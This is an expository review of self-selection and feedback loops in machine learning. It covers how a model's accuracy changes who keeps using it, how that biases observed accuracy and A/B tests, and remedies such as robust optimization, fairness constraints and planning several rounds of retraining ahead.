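# Self-selection and feedback effects: how a model's past accuracy changes who uses it and which inputs it later sees

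## How a model's accuracy changes who uses it and what they bring

In machine learning, self-selection means that people choose whether to use a model and which inputs to give it. A model's past accuracy affects these choices because people tend to keep using a model that has worked well for them and stop using one that has not. Developers usually measure accuracy on the inputs a model receives, so it can seem more accurate than it is once people who got poor results have left. Many developers also retrain on those inputs, and without data from the people who left, the retrained model may perform even worse for them if they return.

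Speech recognition is the standard example. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) begins with a recognizer that serves millions of people and is accurate on average, but is much less accurate for speakers with minority accents. Those speakers become discouraged and some stop using it, so the developer never receives the recordings they would have made.

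This feedback loop can start when a model is less accurate for some users than for others. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. It measured word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing or added words per hundred words spoken, and compared a standard accent in each dataset with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English against standard southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English against mainstream US English. Only two of the eight datasets gave statistically significant evidence that the gap had narrowed over those years. Choosing the worst-served accent makes these gaps large by design, and other comparisons find smaller ones. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested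 recognizers for financial voice assistants on British accents and found that the gap between the best-served and worst-served accent groups was 1.5 points for one model and 9.4 for another. The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on the model.

People whom a voice system misunderstands may change how they speak or stop using it. Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias* describes how its writer repeated a name to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, gave in and used the Americanized pronunciation, and eventually stopped using Siri. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, asked 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in four parts of the United States what they do when a voice system fails to understand them. Respondents could pick several answers; 82.8% said they repeat themselves, and 49.8% said they stop using the technology. Everyone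 in the sample also reported using voice technology regularly, so many of those who "stop" presumably do so only for the moment or with one product. The sample also leaves out people who had quit for good, so the survey cannot measure the rate of permanent departure, which could be higher or lower than 49.8%.

When people stop using a system, it collects less data. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, call this a sampling feedback loop and give the example of non-native speakers who give up Amazon's Alexa or Google Home. They point out that a developer may find the loop hard to detect because the error log has no entries for sentences that nobody spoke to the device. Unwillingness to help is a minor obstacle, since 75.5% of Liang and Wassink's respondents would give voice samples to improve recognition, but ordinary use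 does not collect samples from people who have left.

When the developer retrains the model, standard training minimizes average error over the available recordings, so a group that supplies fewer recordings counts for less. The next version may serve that group worse, and the cycle repeats. The cycle can also start from a balanced user base. In a simulation in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), two groups each begin with about half of a platform's active users. People who receive no recommendations leave, and the group with more interest in the platform's content becomes the majority. For speech recognizers, the full cycle remains a plausible inference from its separate steps. Hashimoto and colleagues and Pagan and colleagues both describe it as possible, but neither group followed a commercial recognizer through it.

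### Three choices

"Leaving" covers several decisions, which show up differently in a developer's records.

People can decide not to use a model, and may instead type, ask somebody else (as 21.9% of Liang and Wassink's respondents do when recognition fails) or go without. When people in a group do this, the group's number of users, lambda, falls.

Where several models compete, people can also choose which one to use. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) give the example of a new social media platform that predicts younger people's tastes better than an established one. Younger people shift their time to the new platform, which then has more data on them to train on, while the older platform has less. People also choose models for reasons other than accuracy. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart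 Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) draw on an experiment in which political identity predicted which AI system people picked, even when they were paid for accurate answers. Republicans were more likely to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude. Habit also mattered, as 71% of participants went back to a model they had favored earlier.

Users' choice of tasks is the hardest for a developer to see. Dean and colleagues note that people may use a service only for what it already does well. Someone might use a voice assistant to set timers but type every message by hand. That person still counts as an active user, so the number of users does not change. Liang and Wassink offered "complete task manually" as an answer at three of their four sites, and 69.0% of the 129 people at those sites picked it. To handle such cases, Dean and colleagues let a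 "subpopulation" in their model stand for a demographic group, a single person or a type of task. The same mathematics applies to all three, and the use rate s can refer to a group of people or a type of input.

People can also change the input itself. In Atlanta, 58.1% of Liang and Wassink's respondents said they change how they speak when a system fails, and one participant on the Gulf Coast reported putting on a "white voice" for Siri when a quick response mattered. The recognizer then receives speech its users have already adapted to it, so its error rate on those recordings understates its error rate on their normal speech.

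### Other kinds of data shift

The data that reach a model change for many reasons, and self-selection is easy to confuse with some of them.

Drift with outside causes would have happened without the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the ageing of a hospital's patients as an example. For a speech recognizer, the equivalent would be new slang, or immigration that changes the mix of accents in a city. Self-selection changes the mix of accents that reaches the recognizer but not the mix in the city.

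People may also alter their features to win a favorable prediction, which researchers study as strategic classification. A loan applicant might change payment patterns to look safer, and a patient who knows that "high-risk" cases receive extra follow-up care might exaggerate symptoms at discharge. Their altered entries stay in the data, whereas a person who self-selects out leaves no entry. The speaker with a "white voice" is a borderline case, who alters an input as the loan applicant does, but only to get an accurate transcript. As with self-selection, the speaker's unaltered speech is missing from the developer's figures.

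Some predictions change the outcome they are about. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe school districts that predict which students will fail to graduate and then spend resources helping them, so that some of those students graduate. Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example in which a model predicts that a patient will probably die, the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Speech recognition does not have this effect, because the words a person said, and hence the correct transcript, are the same whether or not the person uses the recognizer.

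Both strategic behavior and changed outcomes belong to performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they later receive. Its central concept is the distribution map, a function from a model's parameters to the distribution of data that follows deployment. Self-selection fits the broad definition, since a different model would keep different users, but it fits the basic mathematical version less well. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the environment in that version responds only to the current model, regardless of earlier ones, while a person who quit after last year's version may never try this year's. Dean and colleagues add that work on performative prediction before theirs mostly studied changes of features within a single population and left out people's arrivals and departures.

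Institutions' own decisions can also create gaps in their data. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and police record crime mainly where they patrol. Pagan and colleagues distinguish this from the sampling feedback loop. The gap may look the same in both cases, but a bank could collect some of the missing data by lending to a few applicants it would otherwise refuse. A voice-assistant company has no similar way to get data from people who have stopped talking to its product. The literature has paid less attention to the sampling loop than to the other loops. Of the 24 papers that Pagan and colleagues reviewed, three dealt with it.

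### Observed accuracy and full-population accuracy

Observed accuracy is a model's accuracy on the inputs it receives. Full-population accuracy is its accuracy over every person and input it could be used for, including people who don't use it. A short identity relates the two.

Divide the population into groups, or types of input, of equal size. (If the sizes differ, weight every mean below by size.) Each group has a use rate s and an accuracy a. Full-population accuracy is the plain average, mean(a). Observed accuracy counts each group in proportion to its use:

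observed accuracy = mean(s × a) / mean(s)

The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together, and its definition is

Cov(s, a) = mean(s × a) − mean(s) × mean(a)

Solve this for mean(s × a), put the result into the line above, and divide by mean(s):

**observed accuracy = full-population accuracy + Cov(s, a) / mean(s)**

Survey statisticians have long had the same formula. In *Using response probabilities for assessing representativity*, Bethlehem (2012, Statistics Netherlands) gives it as the bias of an average over people who chose to answer a questionnaire, with the probability of answering in place of s. Bethlehem splits the covariance into the correlation between the two quantities times their standard deviations. The bias is zero if every group has the same use rate, however low, or if use is uncorrelated with accuracy. For a given correlation and given standard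 deviations, the bias grows as the average use rate falls.

Because the identity is arithmetic, it holds whatever causes the correlation. If Republicans and Democrats sort themselves between two models for political reasons, and one model happens to be more accurate on the questions its own audience asks, its observed accuracy rises just as it would if people had left because of its errors. The covariance can also be negative. A radiologist who consults a model only on the hardest scans will see it perform worse than it would on all scans. Adverse selection, in which people come forward where the model's error favors them, also lowers its observed accuracy.

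Suppose two groups are the same size. The model is right 90% of the time for group A and 60% of the time for group B, so its accuracy over the full population is 75%. In group A 90% of people use the model, and in group B 60% do. If each group has 100 people and each user submits one input, the 90 users in A get 81 correct answers and the 60 users in B get 36. That is 117 out of 150, or 78%, which is 3 percentage points above the full-population accuracy. The identity gives the same difference, because the covariance of 0.0225 divided by the mean use rate of 0.75 is 0.03.

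If the same shares stay for another round, 81 of the 90 users in A and 36 of the 60 in B remain. Observed accuracy rises to 80.8%, though the model has not changed. With further rounds it approaches 90%, the accuracy for group A, while full-population accuracy stays at 75%. Hashimoto and colleagues use this rule, in which users leave in proportion to the error rate, as a simple example of a retention function, which gives the share of users who stay based on the risk they experienced. In their model, newcomers also arrive each round, which slows the shift in the mix of users.

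How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the accuracy gap. When the use rate equals accuracy, the covariance is the variance of accuracy between the groups, which grows with the square of the gap. If two equal groups average 75% accuracy and are 26 points apart, the largest average gap that Metzger and colleagues found, the first-round distortion is about 2.3 points. With the same average and a gap of 9.4 points, the widest spread for any model in *Mind the Accent Gap*, the distortion is about 0.3 points, which most developers would never notice. But people may react to errors more sharply than this rule assumes, in which case a modest gap in accuracy can produce a wide gap in use.

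More traffic does not remove the bias, because the number of inputs does not appear in the identity. Bethlehem gives the example of 21minuten.nl, a Dutch web survey that about 170,000 people, or 1.3% of the country's adults, completed in 2006. In the worst case, the bias of such a survey could reach 8.6 standard deviations of the quantity of interest, against 0.8 for a random-sample survey with a 60% response rate. Accuracy has a tighter limit, because observed accuracy is a weighted average and can never exceed the accuracy for the best-served group. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) compares a survey on the 2024 US presidential election with the results in each state. In states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, the errors stayed within the usual confidence interval. In California and Texas, which had some of the largest samples, the error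 for Donald Trump exceeded ten standard deviations, because the additional respondents had narrowed the interval without reducing the bias. Similarly, millions of live inputs give a developer a precise estimate of accuracy on the traffic the model receives, which can differ from its accuracy across the whole population.

### Dashboards, satisfaction scores and comparisons of versions

In the first example, the team monitoring the model sees accuracy rise from 78% to 80.8% and might well credit its own recent work. The warning sign is in a separate chart, which shows the number of users falling by 22%, from 150 to 117. An advertising campaign can hide even that drop if it brings in enough new people to keep the total flat.

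Reporting accuracy separately for each group helps only partly. Suppose half of group B has clear recordings and half has noisy ones. The model is right 80% of the time for the clear half and 40% for the noisy half, and use rates are again 80% and 40%. Group B's average accuracy and average use rate are both still 60%, but the team observes an accuracy of 66.7% for the group because the clear half supplies two thirds of its inputs. The identity has to be applied to types of input narrow enough that users and non-users of the same type would get equally good results. A developer's demographic categories will rarely be that narrow.

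A person counts toward a satisfaction score only if they still use the product and choose to answer the survey, so s in the identity is the probability of still using the product multiplied by the probability that a user answers. If 75% of a population uses a product and 2% of its users answer, the average probability of being counted is 1.5%, close to that of the Dutch web survey. The most dissatisfied people may have left and be missing from the score altogether, which by itself raises the average.

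Self-selection can also hide an improvement. In another example, the accuracies are again 90% and 60%, but only 20% of group B uses the model because most of its members gave up on it long ago. A new version then improves accuracy for both groups, and people in B come back.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, group A | 90% | 92% |
| Accuracy, group B | 60% | 75% |
| Use rate, group A | 90% | 90% |
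| Use rate, group B | 20% | 80% |
| Group B's share of users | 18% | 47% |
| Full-population accuracy | 75.0% | 83.5% |
| Cov(s, a) / mean(s) | 9.5 points | 0.5 points |
| **Observed accuracy** | **84.5%** | **84.0%** |

Both groups get better service, yet observed accuracy falls by half a point. Accuracy across the full population rises by 8.5 points, but selection had inflated the old version's observed accuracy by 9.5 points, and nearly all of that inflation disappears when group B returns. A team that releases a version only if observed accuracy improves would withdraw this one, lose group B again, and see observed accuracy recover.

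Software companies often compare versions by A/B testing, randomly assigning people to the old or new version. Suppose the team assigns every account holder, including dormant ones. On the first day, both arms have the old mix of users, and the new version scores 88.9% against 84.5%. As people in group B discover that the model now works for them, they use it more, and the new version's score falls toward 84.0%, below the old version's. Random assignment made the two sets of people alike, but the difference in accuracy then changed which of them used the model. Dividing correct answers by the number of people assigned, instead of the number of answers given, avoids this reversal. With one input from each active person, the old version gives 46.5 correct answers per hundred people assigned and the new one gives 71.4. The weakness of this measure is that anything that increases use, such as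 a push notification, also raises it.

Short tests also distort results because people who use a product constantly are sure to appear in a one-week window, while occasional users may not. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) show in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* that heavy users can account for much of the difference between a short experiment's result and what happens after full release, and they propose a resampling correction. In the example above, the heavy users would come mostly from group A, where the new version gains two points, while the fifteen-point gain is in a group that has hardly begun to return.

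Counting users can reveal that the two arms of a test no longer contain comparable people. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) recommends comparing the number of users in each arm with the number expected, separately for new and returning users. In the case it reports, returning users showed a statistically significant mismatch from the second day. A version that drives away the people it serves badly should produce the same pattern, with a mismatch among returning users but not among new ones.

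## Theory of a single model retrained on the users who stay

The examples so far kept the model fixed while its users came and went. Developers usually refit a deployed model to recent data, so the people who stay also shape the next version. Hashimoto and colleagues reduced this loop to one line of arithmetic, which later authors have extended. In each round a group has lambda users, who experience an average loss R, the group's risk. Some of them return, and b new people join:

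**next lambda = lambda × retention(R) + b**

The retention function can be any smooth rule under which fewer people stay when risk is higher. Before each new round, the developer refits the model by standard empirical risk minimization, which minimizes average loss over everyone present.

Newcomers affect observed accuracy even if nobody retrains the model. Suppose the earlier groups, with accuracies of 90% and 60%, retain users in proportion to accuracy and each gain 100 newcomers every round. Group A settles at 1,000 users and group B at 250, the sizes at which each loses 100 users a round. Observed accuracy then levels off at 84% instead of climbing to 90%, still well above the full-population figure of 75%. Once the developer starts retraining, group A counts for four times as much as group B in fitting the next model, and the two groups' accuracies start to change.

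### How a small difference between groups grows

A fixed point of this process is a set of user numbers that stays the same after retraining, because newcomers replace exactly as many users as leave. It is stable if the numbers return to it after a small disturbance. Hashimoto and colleagues show that a fixed point can treat all groups equally and still be unstable.

Suppose every user in one group has the value +1 and every user in the other has −1. The model makes the same guess θ for everyone, and a user's loss is the squared difference between θ and their value. The best θ is the average value of the current users. Suppose also that a share exp(−R) of each group stays, where R is the group's average loss. If the groups are equal in size, θ is 0, everyone's loss is 1, and 37% of users stay. Newcomers replace the other 63%.

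Now give the +1 group a slight lead, so that it has N + d users and the other group has N − d.

- Retraining moves θ from 0 to d/N, toward the larger group.
- The larger group's risk falls to about 1 − 2d/N, and the smaller group's rises to about 1 + 2d/N.
- The larger group therefore retains a share of about (1/e)(1 + 2d/N), and the smaller group (1/e)(1 − 2d/N).
- After newcomers arrive, the larger group has about N + 3d/e users and the smaller one N − 3d/e.

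The lead has grown by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10. Members of the original surplus who stayed contribute 1/e, and the shift in the model contributes 2/e. While the lead is small, it doubles about every seven rounds, so a model that began perfectly fair becomes unfair because of a chance difference in user numbers.

In the long run θ approaches +1. The favored group then loses nobody and grows by b every round. The other group has a risk of 4, which only 1.8% of its members tolerate. Almost all of its current users are therefore newcomers who try the model once and leave. Average risk among current users falls from 1 toward 0, while the average that weights the two groups equally rises from 1 to 2. A developer who looks only at current users would see the model improve steadily while its risk over the full population doubled.

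For k groups of equal size and equal risk, the fixed point is unstable if

**ρ(G H⁻¹ Gᵀ) > k × (1 − retention) / |slope of retention|**

Each row of G records how one group's risk changes with the model's parameters, and H is the curvature of average risk. Together they measure how much the groups' risks change when the mix of users shifts slightly and the developer refits the model. The largest eigenvalue, ρ, measures the strongest such effect. In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is about 3.4.

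The left side depends on a conflict between groups. If one model is the best possible for every group, G is zero and the instability disappears. A large speech recognizer may come closer to this than a single number can. But the condition assumes unlimited data, and a flexible model can still do badly on an accent with few recordings.

The right side is small for products that people rarely abandon. In the example, instability requires the slope to exceed half the share of users who leave, so if 90% stay each round, any slope above 0.05 is enough. Impatient users can have the opposite effect. If retention is exp(−2R), only 14% stay at the equal split, so most users in the next round are newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers, and the gap shrinks by about a third.

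With some training objectives, no retention function can make the model stable. Hashimoto and colleagues note that this is true when the loss is the plain distance instead of its square. The best guess is then the median, which jumps all the way to the larger group's value as soon as one group outnumbers the other.

*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) proves a more general result for groups that compete for shares of the user base, with no outside stream of newcomers. If groups with better accuracy than the rest grow, and the developer always deploys the most accurate model for the current mix, every stable outcome contains a single group. With two groups, A and B, each fixed model's average accuracy is a straight line when plotted against the mix, from all A to all B. Retraining selects the model with the highest line at each mix, and the upper edge of these lines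 curves upward, so its peaks are at the ends. Because better-served groups grow, the mix moves toward higher average accuracy, and so toward one end or the other.

Actual training methods are not optimal in this sense, and their flaws can keep different groups using the same model. Saig and Rosenfeld trained a network on handwritten digits, with one group supplying mostly even digits and the other mostly odd ones, and mislabeled a fifth of each group's common digits. The network memorized the wrong labels, so each group's data reduced accuracy on the digits that group supplied most. The only equilibrium was a stable mix of both groups, though few developers would add label noise to achieve this.

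### Simulated groups that start equal

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated the loop with a classifier. They drew two groups of points from two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. One straight boundary classified both groups accurately, but the best boundary for either group alone was right only 50% of the time for the other. Each group received 1,000 newcomers per round, and users left in proportion to the error rate.

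The two groups started at equal size. Random fluctuations eventually left one with slightly fewer users, and retraining then shifted the boundary in favor of the other. Checks during the first 100 rounds would have shown a fair and accurate model, but on most runs the smaller group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 that group supplied almost none of the data.

### Training for the worst-off share of users

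Their remedy is distributionally robust optimization, which replaces average loss with the highest average loss over many reweightings of the data. The developer chooses α, the smallest group share to protect, and allows every reweighting whose chi-squared distance from the actual data is at most (1/α − 1)². That distance is the average squared difference between the new weights and 1.

The bound holds because the set of reweightings includes one for every group that makes up at least α of the users. That reweighting drops everyone else and raises the weight of the group's members, to at most 5 if α is 20%. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the risk of any such group, and a developer who lowers it also lowers an upper bound on the risk of all of them. The developer does not need to know who belongs to which group. In practice, training ignores examples whose loss is below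 a cutoff and penalizes the square of the excess above it.

A further result covers later rounds. Suppose two groups send equal numbers of newcomers, no group ever retains more than 90% of its users, and α is 20%. Under the formula, a group then remains above 20% of users as long as at least 75% of its members stay each round. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that a developer can rarely check this condition, because the retention function is unknown. In the two-cloud simulation, robust training kept accuracy at about 80%, and accuracy was 75% even for a group that made up 1% of the data.

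Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on people, in a text autocomplete task. They trained ten word-prediction systems on tweets, five with standard training and five with robust training, and varied the share of African-American English in the training data from 10% to 90%. They then collected 1,000 responses from crowdworkers who had retyped ten tweets, in either African-American or Standard American English, on an on-screen keyboard with suggestions. Workers rated their satisfaction and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The researchers used the share who said yes as the retention rate and put these rates into their formula to simulate later rounds.

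Robust training raised retention for the minority dialect from 0.70 to 0.85 and median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, with a slight loss for the majority dialect. Workers' comments suggested that they valued completed slang more than completed common words, so satisfaction did not track the training loss exactly. The experiment measured how the training data and method affect people's stated willingness to continue, not whether they actually left. Workers were also assigned a dialect to type whether or not they spoke it.

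The method cannot distinguish a neglected group from bad data. A recording with the wrong transcript produces a high loss however good the recognizer is, so it gets the extra weight meant for minority speakers. An adversary could exploit this with deliberately difficult inputs. The bound is also loose for plain error rates, because the worst-case reweighting can combine errors from every group. With α at 20%, once the average error rate passes about 6%, the reweighting can put all the weight on errors, so the bound on each group's error rate is 100%. Hashimoto and colleagues trained on logistic loss, which also measures how wrong a prediction is.

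Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, object that repeated robust training may never settle. In their example, with groups at +1 and −1, θ flips between 0.2 and −0.2 forever as the method favors each group in turn. This happens because they choose the worst-case weights using the previous model's losses and then refit. A developer who solves for the weights and the model together, as the definition of robust training requires, gets θ = 0 in the first round and stays there. Their broader objection still holds, because Hashimoto and colleagues do not prove that robust training converges.

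### Fairness constraints that strengthen the loop

A developer who knows which group each user belongs to might instead require the model to treat the groups equally in each round. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) shows that several common requirements of this kind create the feedback they might seem to prevent.

In the main setting, a model accepts people whose score passes a threshold, which can differ between groups. Without a fairness constraint, the developer gives each group the threshold that minimizes errors on that group. The groups' sizes don't affect this choice, so a shrinking group gets no worse service than before.

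A fairness constraint can require the same threshold for both groups, the same acceptance rate (statistical parity), or the same false positive rate (Zhang and colleagues' version of equal opportunity). Under each requirement, raising one group's threshold means raising the other's. The developer therefore has to compromise between the groups, and minimizing average loss favors the larger one. If people leave because of errors, the smaller group then shrinks, and the next compromise favors it even less. Zhang and colleagues prove that under these conditions a group's share, once it starts to change, keeps moving in the same direction.

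In their simulations, one group came to dominate under these constraints even in cases where the other had more newcomers. They also trained classifiers on a standard census dataset, with groups defined by sex, race or nationality, but had to simulate the departures because the data contain none.

Equalizing the error rate itself does more to preserve group representation. If errors drive departures, groups with the same error rate retain the same share of users, and the ratio of their sizes comes to match the ratio of newcomers. The drawback in this setting is that each group could already have its own best threshold, so the only way to close the gap is to make the model less accurate for the group it serves better. The proportions improve because more people leave that group, while predictions for the other group become no more accurate.

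The right constraint also depends on why people leave. Loan applicants may care more about rejection than about accuracy, in which case equal error rates would not equalize departures. Zhang and colleagues' method for choosing a constraint accounts for several causes of departure and for newcomers who respond to how the model treats people, but the developer must already know the retention function.

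### Planning several rounds ahead

The remedies so far choose the best model for the current round by some criterion. In *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2023) instead plan a sequence of models, aiming for the participating share of every group to approach 100%. They point out that a goal of small differences between groups would be met if all groups shrank to nothing together.

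The method comes from optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time. A forward calculation predicts how many users each group will have under the planned models. A backward calculation then finds how much one more user in each group and round would add to final participation. The developer adjusts each model accordingly and repeats both calculations. In the paper's example, the resulting boundary leans slightly toward the minority, which lowers accuracy somewhat now but retains people whose data will be useful later.

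The planned sequences outperformed the existing methods they were compared with, but all the users were simulated. The plan relies on an estimated model of how users respond, and an error in that model affects every later round.

Saig and Rosenfeld propose a simpler correction for a developer who knows the groups and the target mix. If the target is 50/50 and the current mix is 60/40, the developer trains as if the mix were 40/60. Retraining then moves the mix toward the target instead of away from it. In an image-recognition test, where mirror images formed the second group, the correction kept a mix of both groups stable, and accuracy was 93.5%. Without the correction, one group took over and accuracy was 92.6%.

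### A threshold for losing niche users

Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, reach a less bleak conclusion about ordinary retraining. They model a recommender with two classes of users, one that likes popular items and another that likes niche ones. The recommender predicts a visitor's class from a list of features. A correct prediction makes users of the visitor's class more likely to visit, and a wrong one makes them less likely. The recommender adapts quickly, while users change their habits slowly.

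Niche users leave if the popular class's share of the population exceeds a threshold, which depends on how the two classes' features are distributed. In the baseline simulation the threshold was 35%, so niche users left when the classes were equal in size, and both classes stayed when popular users made up 25%. If the average features of the two classes differ enough, both stay whatever their shares.

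*Stay or Stray* reaches a different outcome from Saig and Rosenfeld's *Evolutionary Prediction Games* because its users apply a different standard. In *Stay or Stray*, a class visits more often whenever the recommender is right about it more than half the time, even if the recommender does better for the other class. This standard fits people who only want a service to be good enough. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, a group shrinks if the model is less accurate for it than for the others, which fits people who can readily switch to something better, as they can when several models compete.

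Shashidhar and colleagues also prove that both classes cannot leave together. This result depends on the 50% standard, because a model fitted to current users cannot be worse than a coin toss for both classes at once. If users expected 80% accuracy, the proof would no longer apply, because the model could easily fall short of that for both classes.

Early growth in every group does not guarantee that all of them will stay, because the threshold moves as visit rates change. In one simulation with equal classes, the threshold started at 53%, and visits from both classes rose. It then fell to 49%, and the niche class began to leave.

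The paper compares its model with about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Close to half of the users who mostly played niche items went 30 days without any activity, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular ones. Fitted to these data, the model predicted that niche users would leave. But niche listeners may leave for other reasons, such as gaps in the catalog, so the comparison does not establish that retraining made their recommendations worse.

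### Stable and optimal models

Performative prediction has two definitions of a good outcome, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) state in *Performative Prediction* using the distribution map, written D(θ) for a model θ.

A model is performatively stable if no other model has lower risk on the data that follow its deployment, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if its risk after deployment is at least as low as any other model's would be if that model were deployed instead. A developer can easily check stability by retraining and seeing whether the model changes, but checking optimality requires knowing the risk that every other model would have had if deployed.

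A model can meet either definition and still fail the people who leave. Jin and colleagues give an example in which two groups make up 70% and 30% of users, and the group with the lower loss gains share. The smaller group disappears within about six rounds of retraining. The final model is performatively stable because it fits everyone who remains. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because a developer who collects data there finds no reason to doubt the model.

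An optimal model can be even worse. In the example with users at +1 and −1, a model that guesses +1 eventually has almost no risk among its users, because nearly everyone at −1 has left. This model is optimal under the long-run version of the definition, while the fair guess of 0 is not. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower risk after deployment: learning to predict the current data better, and steering the data toward something easier to predict. Losing the users who are hardest to serve is a form of steering, and it can be unintentional.

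Retraining converges to a single stable model if

**ε < γ / β**

Here ε is the most the data can move for each unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β is how strongly the loss function's gradient responds to a change in the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the example above, γ and β are equal under squared loss, so this bound guarantees convergence only if the data move less than the model did.

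This condition assumes that D(θ) depends only on the current model, which is rarely true of retention. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) instead lets the next distribution depend on both the model and the current distribution. A stable outcome is then a model and a user population such that retraining on the population returns the same model and deploying that model leaves the population unchanged.

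In the example, if the groups start equal and θ moves slightly, the average over users moves 2/e, or 0.74, times as far one round later. Users who stayed from earlier rounds add another 1/e, which raises the factor to 1.10, so the balance is lost. A developer who measured only the first response would find it below 1 and wrongly expect retraining to restore the balance. The balance is also lost if the developer waits for user numbers to settle before each retraining, because the factor is then 1.16.

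Jin and colleagues give a stricter condition for the version with memory, ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε also limits how strongly the next distribution depends on the present one. In the example, ε would have to be below 0.5. They also design fairness penalties that preserve convergence, such as adding each group's squared loss to the training objective, but a stronger penalty requires a tighter limit on how strongly users react. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the analysis of stability to data that depend in any way on the history of deployed models. This covers retention, including users who never return because of an old version, but stability still refers only to the data the model receives.

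### How much depends on the assumptions

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. The theory therefore relies on assumptions about how users respond, and changing those assumptions can reverse the conclusion of the two-group example. The table gives the factor by which each retraining multiplies a small gap between the groups, so the gap grows when the factor is above 1 and closes when it is below 1.

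| Version of the example | Factor |
|---|---|
| Original: retention exp(−R), constant newcomers | 1.10 |
| Less patient users: retention exp(−2R) | 0.68 |
| Same retention at the equal split, half the sensitivity to risk | 0.74 |
| Newcomers in proportion to each group's current size | 1.74 |

The formula assumes that users respond to their group's true risk, but a person sees only a few results and may misjudge them. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider it more realistic that people react to a model's outputs, or to a simple impression of its behavior, than to its exact parameters. Poor judgment weakens the link between risk and departure, and halving the strength of that link is enough to stabilize the example. In a product that retains 90% of its users each round, poor judgment would be enough only if it made people very insensitive to risk. The laboratory experiments address how well people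 judge accuracy.

People may also react to the number of errors they have seen rather than the average error rate. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulators, users quit after several wrong predictions. If the limit is three, a user quits after 30 inputs on average at 90% accuracy and after 7.5 at 60%. Someone in the 90% group who uses the product all day could therefore quit before an occasional user in the 60% group.

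Treating groups as fixed is another simplification. Saig and Rosenfeld acknowledge that real groups overlap and that their membership changes. Selection also happens within groups, as in the earlier example of clear and noisy recordings, so the members who remain may be unusually easy to serve. Zhang and colleagues find that the imbalance between groups can grow faster when people with different correct labels leave the same group at different rates.

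Of the assumptions in the table, the one about newcomers matters most. A constant stream of newcomers counteracts the loop because it keeps reintroducing the group that the model serves badly. If people join because friends from their own group use the product, a shrinking group also attracts fewer newcomers. The factor then rises to 1.74, and any sensitivity to risk makes the equal split unstable. Advertising aimed at the missing group would restore part of the constant stream, but most of those recruits would leave again unless the model had improved for them.

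Finally, the developer in these models usually retrains only on current users. In practice, a developer may also train on old recordings, so that speakers who have left still influence the model. This slows the feedback loop for as long as the recordings resemble what those speakers would say now.

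## Theory and simulation of several models competing for users

When several models compete, people who leave one usually take their data to another, so a group that one model serves badly may end up with a better model of its own. In the earlier example with users at +1 and −1, two models could fit both groups exactly. But switching narrows the data each developer receives, so a model that suits its own users can become useless to everyone else.

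### How competing models specialize

Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Competing AI*, simulated such a market one user at a time. Each round has four steps.

- A user arrives, drawn at random from the whole population.
- Every model makes a prediction for that user.
- The user picks one model, and is exp(α) times as likely to pick a given correct model as a given wrong one.
- Only the chosen model receives the user's data, including the correct answer, for its next retraining.

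The number α measures how well users can tell which model is right for them. At α = 0 they choose at random. At α = 2 they favor a correct model over a wrong one by about 7 to 1, and at α = 8 by about 3,000 to 1. They need only some hint about which model is likely to give the correct answer, not the answer itself.

All the models use the same learning algorithm and differ only in the small random sample each starts with. Each sample had 3 examples for Postures (records of five hand positions) and Adult Income (census data), and 100 for FashionMNIST (pictures of ten kinds of clothing). This was enough for a model to do slightly better than guessing. The competition then ran for 2,000 to 10,000 rounds.

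When users chose at random, four competing models had similar accuracy on every class. As α rose, the models became accurate on different classes. On Postures, one of four neural networks became good at "stop", one at "fist", one at "fingers", and the fourth at "point" and "grab", and each did poorly on the other hand positions. On Adult Income, where eight models competed, one came to specialize in men and, at higher α, another in women. A model that happened to start out slightly better at fists attracted more users whose inputs were fists, and their data improved it further.

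Competition also leaves each model with less data, which lowers accuracy even without selection. To separate the two effects, Ginart and colleagues reran the simulation but gave each winning model data from a random person instead of from the user who chose it. Compared with this baseline, selection lowered the models' accuracy on the full population, and the drop grew with α. The drop was largest with an intermediate number of models, because with very many models, each received too little data for the bias to build up.

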